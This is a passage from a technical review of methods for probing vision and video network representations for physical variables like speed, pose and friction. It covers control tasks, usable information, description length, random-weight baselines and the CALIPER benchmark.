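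R² = 16 Var(ω) / (Var(θ₀) + 16 Var(ω)) = 4/13 ≈ 0.31

A probe could explain 31% of the variance in speed after four steps even if the network kept only the current angle and no information about motion. Longer clips raise this figure, which reaches 69% after nine steps. The speed scores in the face experiments were far higher than 0.31, so position cannot account for most of them, but a score of 0.3 on the same videos would not have been evidence that the network represented speed.

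The simplest safeguard is to regress speed on the visible positions and report how much adding the representation improves the prediction. Another is to draw the final angle at random and calculate the starting angle from it, so that the last frame alone contains no information about speed.

Probe results also depend on how difficult the speed test is. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) compares linear probes on several frozen encoders, including V-JEPA (a predecessor of V-JEPA 2) and SigLIP, which learned to match single images with text. On one speed test, V-JEPA scored 81.2% and SigLIP 73.5%. When the probe had to choose among three speed ratios, V-JEPA scored 86.7% and SigLIP 36.4%, barely above chance. Judged by the first test alone, an image encoder would seem to capture speed nearly as well as a video model.

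Drozdov, Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun (2024), in *Video Representation Learning with Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, used speed to compare networks that predict features with networks that predict pixels. Their JEPA, VJ-VCR, has a loss term that prevents collapse by keeping its features varied and uncorrelated. On MovingMNIST, where a handwritten digit drifts across a black square and bounces off the edges, VJ-VCR received three frames and predicted the features of the next twelve. On CLEVRER, a set of rendered videos of colliding objects, it received six frames and predicted the features of the next twenty.

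They then froze each network and fitted a linear regression to the predicted features, so the probe read the network's forecast and not its encoding of the input. The target was the digit's speed on MovingMNIST and the speed of the fastest object in the last frame on CLEVRER. The table gives the probes' mean squared errors:

| What the network predicted | MovingMNIST | CLEVRER |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 0.04 | 0.19 |
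| Features and pixels | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Pixels, with the anti-collapse term | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Pixels only | 0.15 | 0.23 |

On MovingMNIST, the feature-predicting network's mean squared error in decoding speed was about a quarter of that of the network trained on pixels alone. Part of that gain came from the anti-collapse term, since adding it to the pixel network cut that network's error by a third. The gap on CLEVRER is much smaller. Drozdov and colleagues report neither the variance of the speeds nor a score for an untrained network, so we can use the errors to rank the four networks but not to judge how well any of them represents speed.

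### Independent factors and held-out combinations

Position and speed are related in the face videos because of how motion works. Other misleading relationships come from how a researcher samples the data. If a simulator tends to give large mugs low speeds, with a correlation of −0.8 between size and speed, a probe that predicts speed from size alone will have an R² of 0.64. Testing on new clips with the same correlation will not expose the problem.

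Researchers should therefore sample every factor independently wherever they control the scene. Xie and colleagues did this with 548 object models, placing each at a random position and orientation against a random background. The test set should contain both new objects and combinations of factors missing from the fitting set.

Held-out combinations can distinguish a probe that reads speed from one that estimates it from position, even when the two agree on typical clips. Suppose one face stays still at 90° and another starts at −90° and turns 30° per frame, reaching 30° at the fifth frame. At that frame, the regression on position from the previous example would estimate 17° per frame for the still face and 13° for the turning one, which is the wrong order, while a probe that reads speed would rank them correctly.

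Independent sampling is impossible with natural video. For instance, cars go faster on straight, wide roads, so the look of the road predicts their speed. The best option in that case is to measure how well the visible factors predict the target without the network, and use that score as a baseline.

### Pose in encoders not trained on it

Image encoders trained for other purposes show how much pose information survives when training does not require it, or even penalises it. In *Self-Supervised Learning of Split Invariant Equivariant Representations*, Garrido, Najman and LeCun (2023) studied this by building 3DIEBench, a dataset of about 2.5 million renderings of 52,472 objects. Each Euler angle is limited to between −90° and 90°. They trained encoders with two established methods, SimCLR and VICReg, which favour discarding pose because they reward a network for producing the same output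 for two views of an object.

Garrido and colleagues then trained a small nonlinear probe to predict the rotation between two views from their frozen representations. The probe's R² was 0.50 for SimCLR and 0.41 for VICReg, compared with 0.76 for a network trained with rotation labels. They attribute the remaining rotation information to the projection head, a few extra layers between the representation and the loss that partly keep training from removing pose from the representation.

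The paper's own method, SIE, predicts the features of one view from those of another, and scored 0.73. But SIE receives the true rotation between the views during training, so its score is not evidence that a network can discover pose by predicting images alone.

In *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) tested large encoders on real photographs. They trained probes to decode depth and surface orientation rather than pose, and made the probes nonlinear, arguing that there is no clear reason for a network to encode 3D properties linearly. They also tested whether features matched the same physical point across two views. DINOv2 did best on depth and surface orientation, but every model matched points less accurately as the change in viewpoint grew. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, fell from among the best at small changes to among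 the worst at large ones. El Banani and colleagues conclude that the representations are "view-consistent, not 3D consistent".

Direct tests of pose have given somewhat more favourable results. *ImageNet3D* (2024) fitted linear probes for object pose to frozen encoders and counted answers within 30° as correct. DINOv2 again came first, but the gaps between models were much smaller than in the earlier study. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025) argues that depth and consistency across views are not necessarily the best measures for comparing families of models.

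Yeasmin and colleagues tested 31 encoders and found that most were somewhat sensitive to pose, but larger encoders were not consistently better. On real photographs, DINOv3-Small, with 21 million parameters, beat DINOv2-Giant, with 1.1 billion. An intermediate layer always gave the best result on rendered views, and the best layer for photographs was deeper than that. Their test is stricter than a linear probe in one respect, because it requires similar poses to have similar features overall. A probe can read pose from a few directions in feature space that have little effect on overall similarity.

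Training on several views of a scene helps with the weakness that El Banani and colleagues found. *DINOcular* (2026) repeated their matching test with an encoder trained this way and found the clearest benefit when the viewpoint changed by a large amount. On indoor scenes, the small version of the encoder outperformed a larger DINOv3 model (ViT-B).

Rotation in particular may be easier to decode from video models than from other encoders. *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant* (2026) compared how well probes decode robot movements from different encoders. Probes could partly decode translation and the gripper's state even from weak encoders, but rotation scores fell sharply for nearly all encoders except the predictive video models, and V-JEPA did best. The comparison does not show that prediction is the cause, since the encoders also differ in architecture and training data.

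Supervised networks can also represent variables they were not trained to estimate. Xie and colleagues trained networks to estimate a single variable, such as an object's distance, and then decoded others. In networks trained only to estimate distance, category became easier to decode from the intermediate layers when the training images included more categories of object. The final layers sometimes showed the opposite effect. In networks trained to name the category, adding variation in position made position harder to decode from the last two layers.

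How the researcher condenses an image's features can matter more than the choice of encoder. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?*, decoded head pose from photographs of 20 people, fitting linear probes on 16 of them and testing on the other four. With features averaged over the whole image, DINOv3 had an R² of 0.607 and DINOv2 had 0.532. DINOv2's R² for roll, the sideways tilt of the head, was 0.052. Without changing the network, Shkolnikov replaced the plain average with a learned weighting of image regions, which raised DINOv2's R² for roll to 0.779 and its overall R² to 0.892. The heads filled only part of each picture, so averaging had diluted the relevant features with background.

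## What the representation offers and what the probe works out itself

The learned weighting of image regions that raised DINOv2's head-pose score was part of the probe, not the network. Every probe does some of the computation itself, which is why many researchers keep their probes small. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2020) argues instead for using the most accurate probe available, however complex. Its argument also shows why a probe score should not simply be read as "the network contains this variable".

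### The information-theoretic objection

Let x be a video clip, y the mug's speed and h = f(x) the network's representation of the clip. The mutual information between y and h is the drop in uncertainty about the speed that comes from knowing h:

I(y; h) = H(y) − H(y | h)

Here H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify the speed. The network computes h from the clip alone, so h cannot contain any information about the speed that the clip lacks. This is the data-processing inequality, I(y; f(x)) ≤ I(y; x).

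Now suppose the network never gives two different clips exactly the same representation. Then some function f⁻¹ turns h back into x, and applying the inequality to f⁻¹ gives I(y; x) ≤ I(y; h), so the two quantities must be equal. Pimentel and colleagues prove this for BERT, a language model, where the assumption is mild because two vectors of real numbers are very unlikely to match exactly. The same reasoning applies to video, and even to many networks with random weights. A strong enough probe could undo the network's processing and then estimate the speed from the pixels. Its score would depend on the videos and be the same for every such network.

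The case for strong probes follows from a bound. If a probe q has an average loss of H_q(y | h) bits, then

I(y; h) ≥ H(y) − H_q(y | h)

so a more accurate probe gives a tighter estimate of the information. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the representation encodes a property or the probe has merely learned the task, because the two are the same thing.

In the same paper, Pimentel and colleagues trained deep probes to identify parts of speech in eleven languages, using either BERT's vectors or fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence. BERT's vector determines which word it stands for, so it must contain at least as much information about the part of speech as the fastText vector. Yet the estimate of this information was lower for BERT in six of the eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the limited training data and conclude that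 researchers should try to define how easily a probe can extract information.

Exact invertibility also guarantees little in practice. If the representations of two clips with different speeds differ only in the tenth decimal place, the speed can be decoded in theory, but no realistic probe could do it.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer the missing definition. They begin with an intercepted message in code. It has high mutual information with the sender's plans, because unlimited computation would break the code, but it is useless to anyone who cannot decrypt it. They therefore measure information relative to a set V of predictors that the reader is able to use:

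H_V(y | h) = the lowest expected loss, −log q(y | h), over all q in V

I_V(h → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y | h)

where H_V(y) is the lowest loss for predictors in V that ignore h. If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains linear predictors with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, it is R² times the variance of y. In the earlier worked example, the four test speeds had a variance of 5 and the probe's R² was 0.9, so the estimate of the usable information is 4.5 out of a possible 5.

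Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase with processing. Decrypting a message increases the information a human reader can use. Similarly, a layer that converts moving pixels into a speed signal increases the information a linear probe can use, so the probe can do better on a later layer than on an earlier one.

Usable information also cannot be negative, because V must include predictors that ignore h. So a negative R² on test clips means that the probe learned something from its fitting set that did not hold on the test clips. Xu and colleagues prove that the gap between estimated and true usable information shrinks as the sample grows, and that their bound on this gap is looser for richer sets of predictors. A larger probe can extract more information in principle, but measuring the gain takes more data.

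The claim that a representation contains an object's speed is incomplete without specifying which class of probes can decode that speed. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) similarly notes that the same information may take very different amounts of data or decoder complexity to extract.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They tested probes for part of speech on ELMo, a language model whose vectors depend on the surrounding sentence. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same 45 and used that tag wherever the word appeared. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They define

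selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and found the following on ELMo's first contextual layer, where an MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network with at least one hidden layer:

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

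The larger MLP is barely more accurate than the linear probe on the real task but far better at memorising. Cutting it to ten hidden units barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, did not reliably help. Even the linear probe got 71.2% of the arbitrary tags right, so linearity alone doesn't stop a probe from memorising.

Selectivity can also change how two layers compare. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer score well partly because words are easier to recognise there. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang compare them to craftspeople, because a probe's result depends on its own ability as well as on the representation it is given.

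For continuous variables, the usual control is to shuffle the targets. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider train a control probe to predict shuffled values of each variable from the simulator's true state. They express each network's decoding error as a percentage of the control's error. *Refit the Probe* (2026), a study of small sequence models, shuffles whole sequences of labels as units, which preserves how the labels change over time. This seems better for video, where neighbouring frames have similar angles.

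These shuffles test something different from Hewitt and Liang's control. In that control, words recur in the test sentences, so memorising their tags still helps. A shuffled speed belongs to one clip, so memorising it doesn't help with a new clip, and the probe can do no better than guess near the mean. Consistent with this, average control accuracy in *Refit the Probe* stayed between 49.8% and 50.2% on a task where chance is 50%. A shuffled control of this kind can catch errors in the procedure, such as test clips leaking into the fitting set, but is little help in judging the probe's capacity.

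A closer analogue would be to give each mug a random number and test the probe on new views of the same mugs. The probe's accuracy would show how well a probe could do by recognising individual mugs. If the researcher holds out whole mugs, as in a good pose test, memorising individual mugs cannot help with either the real task or the control.

### Why control tasks can mislead

Pimentel and colleagues object that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for selectivity means choosing ones that are bad at memorising. Much of knowing a language is memorising words, so it is strange to penalise a probe for doing it. The objection is weaker for pose or speed, because a probe that has memorised which speed goes with one mug's appearance has not decoded speed from the representation.

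A more damaging result comes from Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*. They replaced the probe with a learned prefix, a series of vectors placed before the input that steers a frozen GPT-2 language model into producing the label itself. They compared this method with a linear and an MLP probe, using both a control task and a copy of GPT-2 with random weights:

| Method | Trained GPT-2, real task (%) | Trained GPT-2, control (%) | Selectivity | Random GPT-2, real task (%) | Random GPT-2, control (%) |
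|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prefix | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

The prefix has the worst selectivity of the three, which suggests that it learns the most by itself. On the random network, however, it learns almost nothing and scores barely above the 12.58% that comes from always giving the most common tag. These results conflict because control accuracy was supposed to depend only on the probe, yet the prefix's control accuracy fell from 74.48% to 7.66% when only the network's weights changed. A probe needs the word's identity to do a control task, and a trained network may make that identity easy to get. Low selectivity can therefore mean that the representation identifies words well, and the same would apply to representations of mugs.

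Random representations can also serve as a control. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising the representations is equivalent to randomising the targets, but the results for GPT-2 suggest that the two controls can rank real probes differently.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, score a probe by how much effort it takes to reach its accuracy. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the representations, but only the sender has the labels. If a probe assigns probability p to the correct label, the sender can transmit that label in −log₂ p bits. The receiver does not have the probe either, so the total number of bits has to account for the probe too.

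One method, the online code, avoids sending the probe directly. The sender transmits a small first block of t₁ labels without a probe, which costs log₂ K bits per label for K classes. Both sides train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that learns from few examples makes the later blocks cheap. The alternative, a variational code, charges for the weights explicitly. It treats them as uncertain, with a distribution β, and adds the divergence of β from a prior α that the two sides agreed beforehand:

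L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)]

Weights that need little precision take few bits to send. The online code is easier to use because it only requires training an ordinary probe on growing subsets of the data.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a two-hidden-layer MLP. On ELMo's embedding layer, which ignores context, the probe was more accurate on the control task (96.3%) than on parts of speech (93.7%). Description length, measured with the online code, distinguished the tasks correctly, at 302 kilobits for the control task and 173 for parts of speech. Across ten probe settings on this layer, comparing accuracies gave the wrong result in eight, while comparing description lengths gave the right result in all ten.

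The same idea works for a continuous variable. If the errors are Gaussian, a probe saves about −½ log₂(1 − R²) bits per clip compared with guessing the mean, or 1.7 bits at an R² of 0.9. The online code adds up these savings as the fitting set grows, so the code is shorter when R² rises early. On the cube task from *PhyLatent*, cutting the fitting data to 1% lowered the probe's R² from 0.74 to 0.27 on LeWorldModel, but only from 0.87 to 0.61 on the paper's own network. A probe needs far fewer examples to learn the variables from the paper's network, which is less surprising given that the network's training used related physical quantities as targets.

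### What a linear probe can establish

Linear probes remain the best default. They were the most selective probes that Hewitt and Liang tested, and ridge probes take little compute to fit and are repeatable. A variable that a linear probe can read is also available to a typical next layer in a single step, because that layer's units start by computing weighted sums of the current activations.

A representation can contain a variable even if a linear probe recovers it poorly. In Two-Room, a task where a dot moves between two rooms, Maes and colleagues probed DINO-WM, a world model built on frozen DINOv2 features. The correlation for the dot's position was 0.824 with a linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the features, and 0.999 with an MLP.

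If an MLP also fails to decode a variable, the representation is more likely to lack it. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) probed CLIP, a model that matches images with text, for spatial relations in sentences. At the last layer, replacing the linear probe with an MLP raised the score only from 0.066 to 0.086, which suggests that the relation was lost and not just stored nonlinearly. But a more flexible probe can also do worse. On a plain list of the words in each sentence, the MLP scored 0.218 and the linear probe 0.359.

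A high linear score has its own limits. It depends on the layer, on how the researcher pools the features and on how much data the probe receives, and it does not show that the representation is organised around the variable. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) makes this last point precise. It says that a network implements a linear world model of some variables z if

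f(x) = μ + Wz̃ + ε

where z̃ is z rescaled so that its components are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and the leftover ε has little variance compared with Wz̃. Suppose a representation has 1,000 independent activations of equal variance and one of them equals the mug's speed. A linear probe can score 1, but the leftover variance is 999 times the variance due to speed. Any computation that uses distances between whole representations would almost ignore the speed.

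### A worked case: the Push-T task

In Push-T, a dot pushes a T-shaped block across a flat surface to a target position and angle. Maes and colleagues trained LeWorldModel on 20,000 recorded episodes and probed its 192-number representation for the dot's position, the block's position and the block's angle. They compared it with DINO-WM and with PLDM, another JEPA trained from pixels. *Fast LeWorldModel* (Gao and Xu, 2026) applied the same protocol to a variant that predicts the results of one, two or more actions in parallel, whereas the original predicts one step at a time.

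The table combines their results, with mean squared error before the slash and the correlation r after it:

| Variable | Network | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot position | DINO-WM | 1.888 / 0.977 | 0.003 / 0.999 |
| | PLDM | 0.090 / 0.955 | 0.014 / 0.993 |
| | LeWorldModel | 0.052 / 0.974 | 0.004 / 0.998 |
| | Fast LeWorldModel | 0.048 / 0.976 | 0.001 / 1.000 |
| Block position | DINO-WM | 0.006 / 0.997 | 0.002 / 0.999 |
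| | PLDM | 0.122 / 0.938 | 0.011 / 0.994 |
| | LeWorldModel | 0.029 / 0.986 | 0.001 / 0.999 |
| | Fast LeWorldModel | 0.029 / 0.987 | 0.000 / 1.000 |
| Block angle | DINO-WM | 0.050 / 0.979 | 0.009 / 0.995 |
| | PLDM | 0.446 / 0.745 | 0.056 / 0.972 |
| | LeWorldModel | 0.187 / 0.902 | 0.021 / 0.990 |
| | Fast LeWorldModel | 0.314 / 0.828 | 0.009 / 0.995 |

In most rows, 1 minus the error is very close to r². This suggests that the targets have a variance of 1, so that 1 minus the error is the R². The clear exception is the linear probe for the dot's position on DINO-WM. Its correlation is the highest of the four, but its error is also the highest, at 1.888, which would mean an R² of about −0.9. The predictions must follow the true positions closely but have the wrong offset or scale.

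A linear probe recovers the two positions almost equally well from LeWorldModel and its fast variant. For the block's angle, which model does better depends on the probe. A linear probe gives an R² of about 0.81 for LeWorldModel and 0.69 for the fast variant, but with an MLP probe the fast variant has less than half of LeWorldModel's error.

A weighted sum recovers the angle more accurately from LeWorldModel, but a small trained network, the MLP, recovers it more accurately from the fast variant. The linear result does not show that the fast variant has lost information about the angle, and the MLP's R² of 0.99 on that variant rules out any large loss. The MLP result does not prove that LeWorldModel contains less information about the angle, because every probe gives only a lower bound on the information in a representation, and a better probe might close the gap.

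Gao and Xu argue that their training objective, predicting the effects of several actions, forces the network to keep fine physical detail. That is plausible, but a network can score as high as theirs on the angle without this objective. DINO-WM, which their probing table leaves out, has the same MLP score for the angle, and its encoder is a frozen image network that was never trained on actions.

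The linear ranking may also depend on how the angle is encoded. *GOLeWM* probes Push-T for the raw angle, which wraps around. If the other two studies did the same, the earlier limit of 0.61 would apply to the linear R² of a representation containing only sin θ and cos θ. Adding sin 2θ would raise the limit to 0.76, and then adding sin 3θ would raise it to 0.83. Two networks could then both represent the angle perfectly and still differ by as much as these two do. But wrap-around is unlikely to explain the whole gap between linear and MLP probes. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) trained a version of LeWorldModel on 3D points and probed for a direction vector, which doesn't wrap around. The correlation still rose from 0.891 with a linear probe to 0.992 with an MLP.

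*Sub-JEPA* (2026), which changes LeWorldModel's anti-collapse term, shows a similar pattern. It matches or beats LeWorldModel on most Push-T probes but does slightly worse when a linear probe predicts the angle.

Nonlinear probes also differ from one another. The probe in *GOLeWM* has one hidden layer of 256 units, while the point-cloud study uses two of 512. In *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026), the MLPs usually score below ridge regression, which can only be a failure of training or data, because an MLP can approximate any linear function. For the block's horizontal position, LeWorldModel has an R² of 0.969 with ridge regression and 0.922 with the MLP. A competing network, SCALE, scores higher than LeWorldModel with ridge regression (0.982) but lower with the MLP (0.901). This reversal resembles the one between LeWorldModel and its fast variant,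 but it is much weaker evidence about the networks, because the MLP extracted less than even a linear probe could. The study sensibly compares networks only on the same type of probe.

Neither ranking on the block's angle predicted the two networks' planning performance. In Gao and Xu's main comparison, LeWorldModel and the fast variant both completed 96% of Push-T tasks. Networks with nearly equal probe scores can also differ widely in planning success. The four working models in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* all had a linear R² of about 0.9, but their success rates ranged from 49% to 93%.

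## What training added beyond an untrained network

A probe can do well on a network whose weights are still random. In the rotating-face experiments, one regression on an untrained network had an r² of about 0.83. To find out what training added, researchers need to compare the probe's results on the trained network with its results on an untrained copy, and with other baselines.

### Why random networks decode well

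The simplest random network is a single linear layer. Let x be a frame of p pixels and h = Φᵀx the layer's d activations, where Φ is a p × d matrix of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/d. Suppose an object's position is a weighted sum of the pixels, y = β·x, as it roughly is for a bright object on a dark background. A probe with weights Φᵀβ then predicts

ŷ = βᵀΦΦᵀx

Over many random draws, ΦΦᵀ averages to the identity matrix, so the prediction is right on average. Any single draw gives some error, which shrinks as the layer widens.

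Thanei, Heinze and Meinshausen (2017), in *Random Projections For Large-Scale Regression*, discuss a bound on the expected error. For a noise-free target that lies along one principal component of the pixels, with a share α of their total variance, the bound works out as

1 − R² ≤ (1 + 1/α) / d

With 768 activations, a common width for vision networks, a probe leaves at most 1.4% of a variable unexplained if that variable accounts for 10% of the pixel variance. The limit rises to 13% for a variable that accounts for 1% of the pixel variance, and at 0.1% there is no guarantee. A random layer therefore tends to preserve the position of a large object but may lose the position of a small one.

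Real networks also apply nonlinear functions such as ReLU. *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* (Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein, 2015) proved that random layers with such functions still roughly preserve the geometry of data that vary in only a few ways, well enough to recover a layer's input from its output. ReLU distorts this geometry unevenly, shrinking the distance between two inputs more when the angle between them is small.

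Nonlinearity can help a linear probe by giving it many curved functions of the input to combine. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* demonstrates this by passing two hidden variables through a fixed set of 256 random cosine functions and then an untrained two-layer network. A linear probe recovered both variables almost perfectly once the network had about 100 hidden units. Beyond that width, training the network made no difference to the probe's score.

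Estimating the mug's speed also requires memory, which a random recurrent network can provide. *Circuit design in biology and machine learning* (2024) describes how randomly connected recurrent networks store information about recent inputs. If the current activations contain traces of the mug's last two angles, a linear probe can subtract one from the other.

How much a random network preserves in practice depends on the variable. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* also tested DINOv3 on simple drawn scenes with four people and two animals. A linear probe decoded their positions from the trained network with a mean R² of 0.88. With an untrained copy, R² was 0.41 for the people and 0.17 for the animals. The bound would suggest a lower score for the animals because they are smaller.

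The apparent gain from training also depends on the probe. The untrained DINOv3 averages 0.33 with a fixed ridge penalty, which is harsher on the random network because its activations vary less. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation doubled the average to 0.66, although a gap remained for the animals. *RigidBench* (Jain and Wu, 2026) reports a similar dependence on the probe when decoding object position from Wan 2.2, a large video generator. The benefit of training was clearest with a linear probe, and an MLP narrowed the gap between the trained and untrained networks. The paper notes that Wan's input is already laid out in space, so even a random version of the network has positional structure to pass on.

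### What each baseline rules out

Random weights are the usual baseline, but a predictive network could beat them for reasons that have nothing to do with learning how the world changes. Four other baselines help to narrow down the explanation:

| Baseline | What it has in common with the predictive network | Explanation that a clear gain over it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Architecture and input | The architecture made the variable readable without training |
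| Raw pixels | Input | A linear probe could already read the variable from the input |
| Frame differences | Input, after subtracting successive frames | Simple motion detection is enough |
| Static training | Architecture and images, but no information about time | Learning the look of single frames is enough |
| Training on false dynamics | Architecture, objective and starting images | Learning to predict any smooth change is enough |

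A random network can make a variable harder to read than it is in the raw input, so the raw input is a useful baseline alongside random weights. *The (Butter)fly Dream* (2026) studies a vision model whose connections follow a map of real neural wiring. The model had to detect changes to the timing of image sequences, and was scored by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. On a change that left the statistics of individual frames intact, 50 trained versions of the model averaged 0.73, compared with 0.54 for untrained versions and 0.56 for a control that used only image brightness. With stronger changes, the brightness control reached 0.84, but the untrained model never exceeded 0.63. Comparing the trained model only with an untrained one would have greatly exaggerated what training achieved.

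Many comparisons leave out the untrained network, including the one in *Representation Learning for Spatiotemporal Physical Systems* (2026). Qu, Morel and colleagues trained a JEPA and a masked autoencoder, which fills in hidden pixels, on simulations of three fluid-like systems. They fitted probes for physical parameters such as the Reynolds number, the ratio of inertial to viscous forces. The JEPA had the lower mean squared error on all three systems (0.079 against 0.160, 0.38 against 0.67, and 0.13 against 0.18). They conclude that predicting features preserves more physical information than predicting pixels.

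But the JEPA's encoder was a convolutional network, and the autoencoder's was a transformer. Without an untrained copy of each, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the objective and how much from the architecture. *PDE-JEPA* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that physical parameters were easier to decode from predictive features than from reconstructive ones, so the finding may well hold up, but we still wouldn't know how much training contributed.

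### CALIPER

Mehta and Baviskar (2026), in *CALIPER*, asked whether the usual tests can distinguish a trained network from a random one. In their simulation, a puck strikes a box of unknown mass (0.15 to 0.75 kg) and friction coefficient (0.12 to 0.32). Neither value is related to the box's size or colour, so they can't be inferred from a still image.

The puck first hits the box in two calibration strikes, at 0.45 and 0.75 m/s, and the frozen network receives complete clips of both slides. The third strike is at a new speed, and its clip stops at the moment of contact. A ridge regression uses the network's features for the three clips, along with the puck's new speed, to predict the logarithm of the distance the box will slide.

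A textbook approximation shows what the regression needs. A puck of mass M moving at speed v sends a box of mass m off at speed u = (1 + e)Mv / (M + m), where e measures how bouncy the collision is. Friction μ then stops the box after a distance s = u² / 2μg. Taking logarithms gives

log s = 2 log v + c

c = 2 log[(1 + e)M / (M + m)] − log(2μg)

The constant c differs between boxes but does not depend on speed, so one complete slide determines it. A box that slides 8 cm after a strike at 0.45 m/s should slide about 14 cm after one at 0.60 m/s. The task therefore requires that the distance the box slid can be decoded from the features, but it does not require separating mass from friction. Consistent with this, a regression on the true calibration distances has an R² of 0.992.

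Mehta and Baviskar checked that the regression relies on the box's own history by replacing that box's calibration clips with those of a different box. Any accuracy that remained would have to come from something else.

They ran the test on 2,000 episodes in two kinds of scene. In the clean scene, the camera and lighting are fixed and the table holds only the puck and the box. In the varied scene, the camera position, lighting, floor colour and two extra objects change from clip to clip. They compared V-JEPA 2 with VideoMAE (a video network trained to fill in hidden pixels), three image encoders (VC-1, R3M and DINOv2), a vision transformer with random weights, raw pixels and frame differences. The last column of the table is from a further test, in which the regression chose a push speed for a given target distance and the simulator carried out the push:

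| Representation | R², clean scene | R², varied scene | Median miss, varied scene (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.995 | 0.974 | 4.0 |
| Frame differences | 0.996 | 0.944 | 5.7 |
| VideoMAE | 0.994 | 0.912 | 7.1 |
| Raw pixels | 0.996 | 0.861 | 8.5 |
| VC-1 | 0.985 | 0.712 | 13.2 |
| R3M | 0.990 | 0.703 | 12.7 |
| DINOv2 | 0.980 | 0.673 | 13.5 |
| Random network | 0.977 | 0.476 | 19.6 |
| Puck speed alone | 0.524 | 0.514 | 19.0 |

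In the clean scene, the calibration clips raised R² by about 0.50 for every representation and the swap removed the whole gain, so the swap test worked as intended. But all eight representations scored within 0.02 of one another. With a fixed camera, each position on the table always maps to the same pixels, so a weighted sum of pixels gives the distance, and a random network preserves that information. A researcher who ran only this version might conclude that the random network had inferred the box's physical properties as well as V-JEPA 2 had.

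The varied scene used the same physics and regression, but the scores spread over a range of 0.50. V-JEPA 2's score fell by only 0.02, while the random network did no better than the puck's speed alone because its features could not distinguish a moving box from a moved camera.

V-JEPA 2, which was trained on video prediction, had a real advantage, but the size of that advantage depends on the baseline. It beat the random network by 0.50, raw pixels by 0.11 and frame differences by only 0.03. Subtracting frames, which involves no learning, beat VideoMAE and every image encoder. Mehta and Baviskar suspect that their camera movements were small enough for a difference image to locate the moving box, and they did not test larger ones. V-JEPA 2's lead over frame differences was wider when data were scarce, at 0.716 to 0.595 with 75 episodes.

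It is also unclear how much of V-JEPA 2's lead over the random network comes from its training. V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE process several frames together, while the random network and the three image encoders process them one at a time. Testing an untrained copy of V-JEPA 2 would have separated the effect of training from that of architecture. The results for R3M and VC-1 do suggest that exposure to video is not enough. Both learned from the same first-person video, with different objectives, and both fell to about 0.7.

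Ordinary probes gave a very different result. When Mehta and Baviskar averaged the random network's features over the frames of a clip, a linear probe for friction had an R² of 0.361. Concatenating the features instead raised it to 0.672. Friction determines how quickly the box slows down, so estimating it requires the box's position at successive moments, which averaging blurs together. With concatenated features, the random network beat both VC-1 (0.633) and DINOv2 (0.451). Concatenation did not change how well the random network's features predicted the slide.

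Mehta and Baviskar also erased mass from the representations, removing directions until no linear probe could decode it, and then refitted the slide prediction. For raw pixels, this lowered R² by 0.001 in the clean scene and by 0.350 in the varied one. They attribute the difference to redundancy, since with a fixed camera the pixels contain the box's position in every frame and the regression doesn't need the erased directions. The importance of a decodable variable can therefore depend on what other information the scene provides, even for the same representation.

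A benchmark can also fail because the changes it makes have no effect. Mehta and Baviskar checked their own earlier benchmark, which compared pairs of scenes that differed in one physical property. In 13 of its 20 combinations of task and property, the change moved the simulated outcome by less than 10⁻⁴, so there was nothing for a network to detect. In some tasks the object just fell, and neither mass nor friction affects free fall. The same code substituted random weights whenever a trained network failed to load, so one column of results labelled as a physics-aware world model had come from a random network.

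They recommend that benchmark designers simulate the effect of each change before testing any network, report the gaps between random features, raw pixels and the best model, and support any claim that a representation uses a property with a swap or an erasure. The first two steps take little effort and would have exposed the clean scene and the faulty benchmark.

### A pre-registered test on fluids

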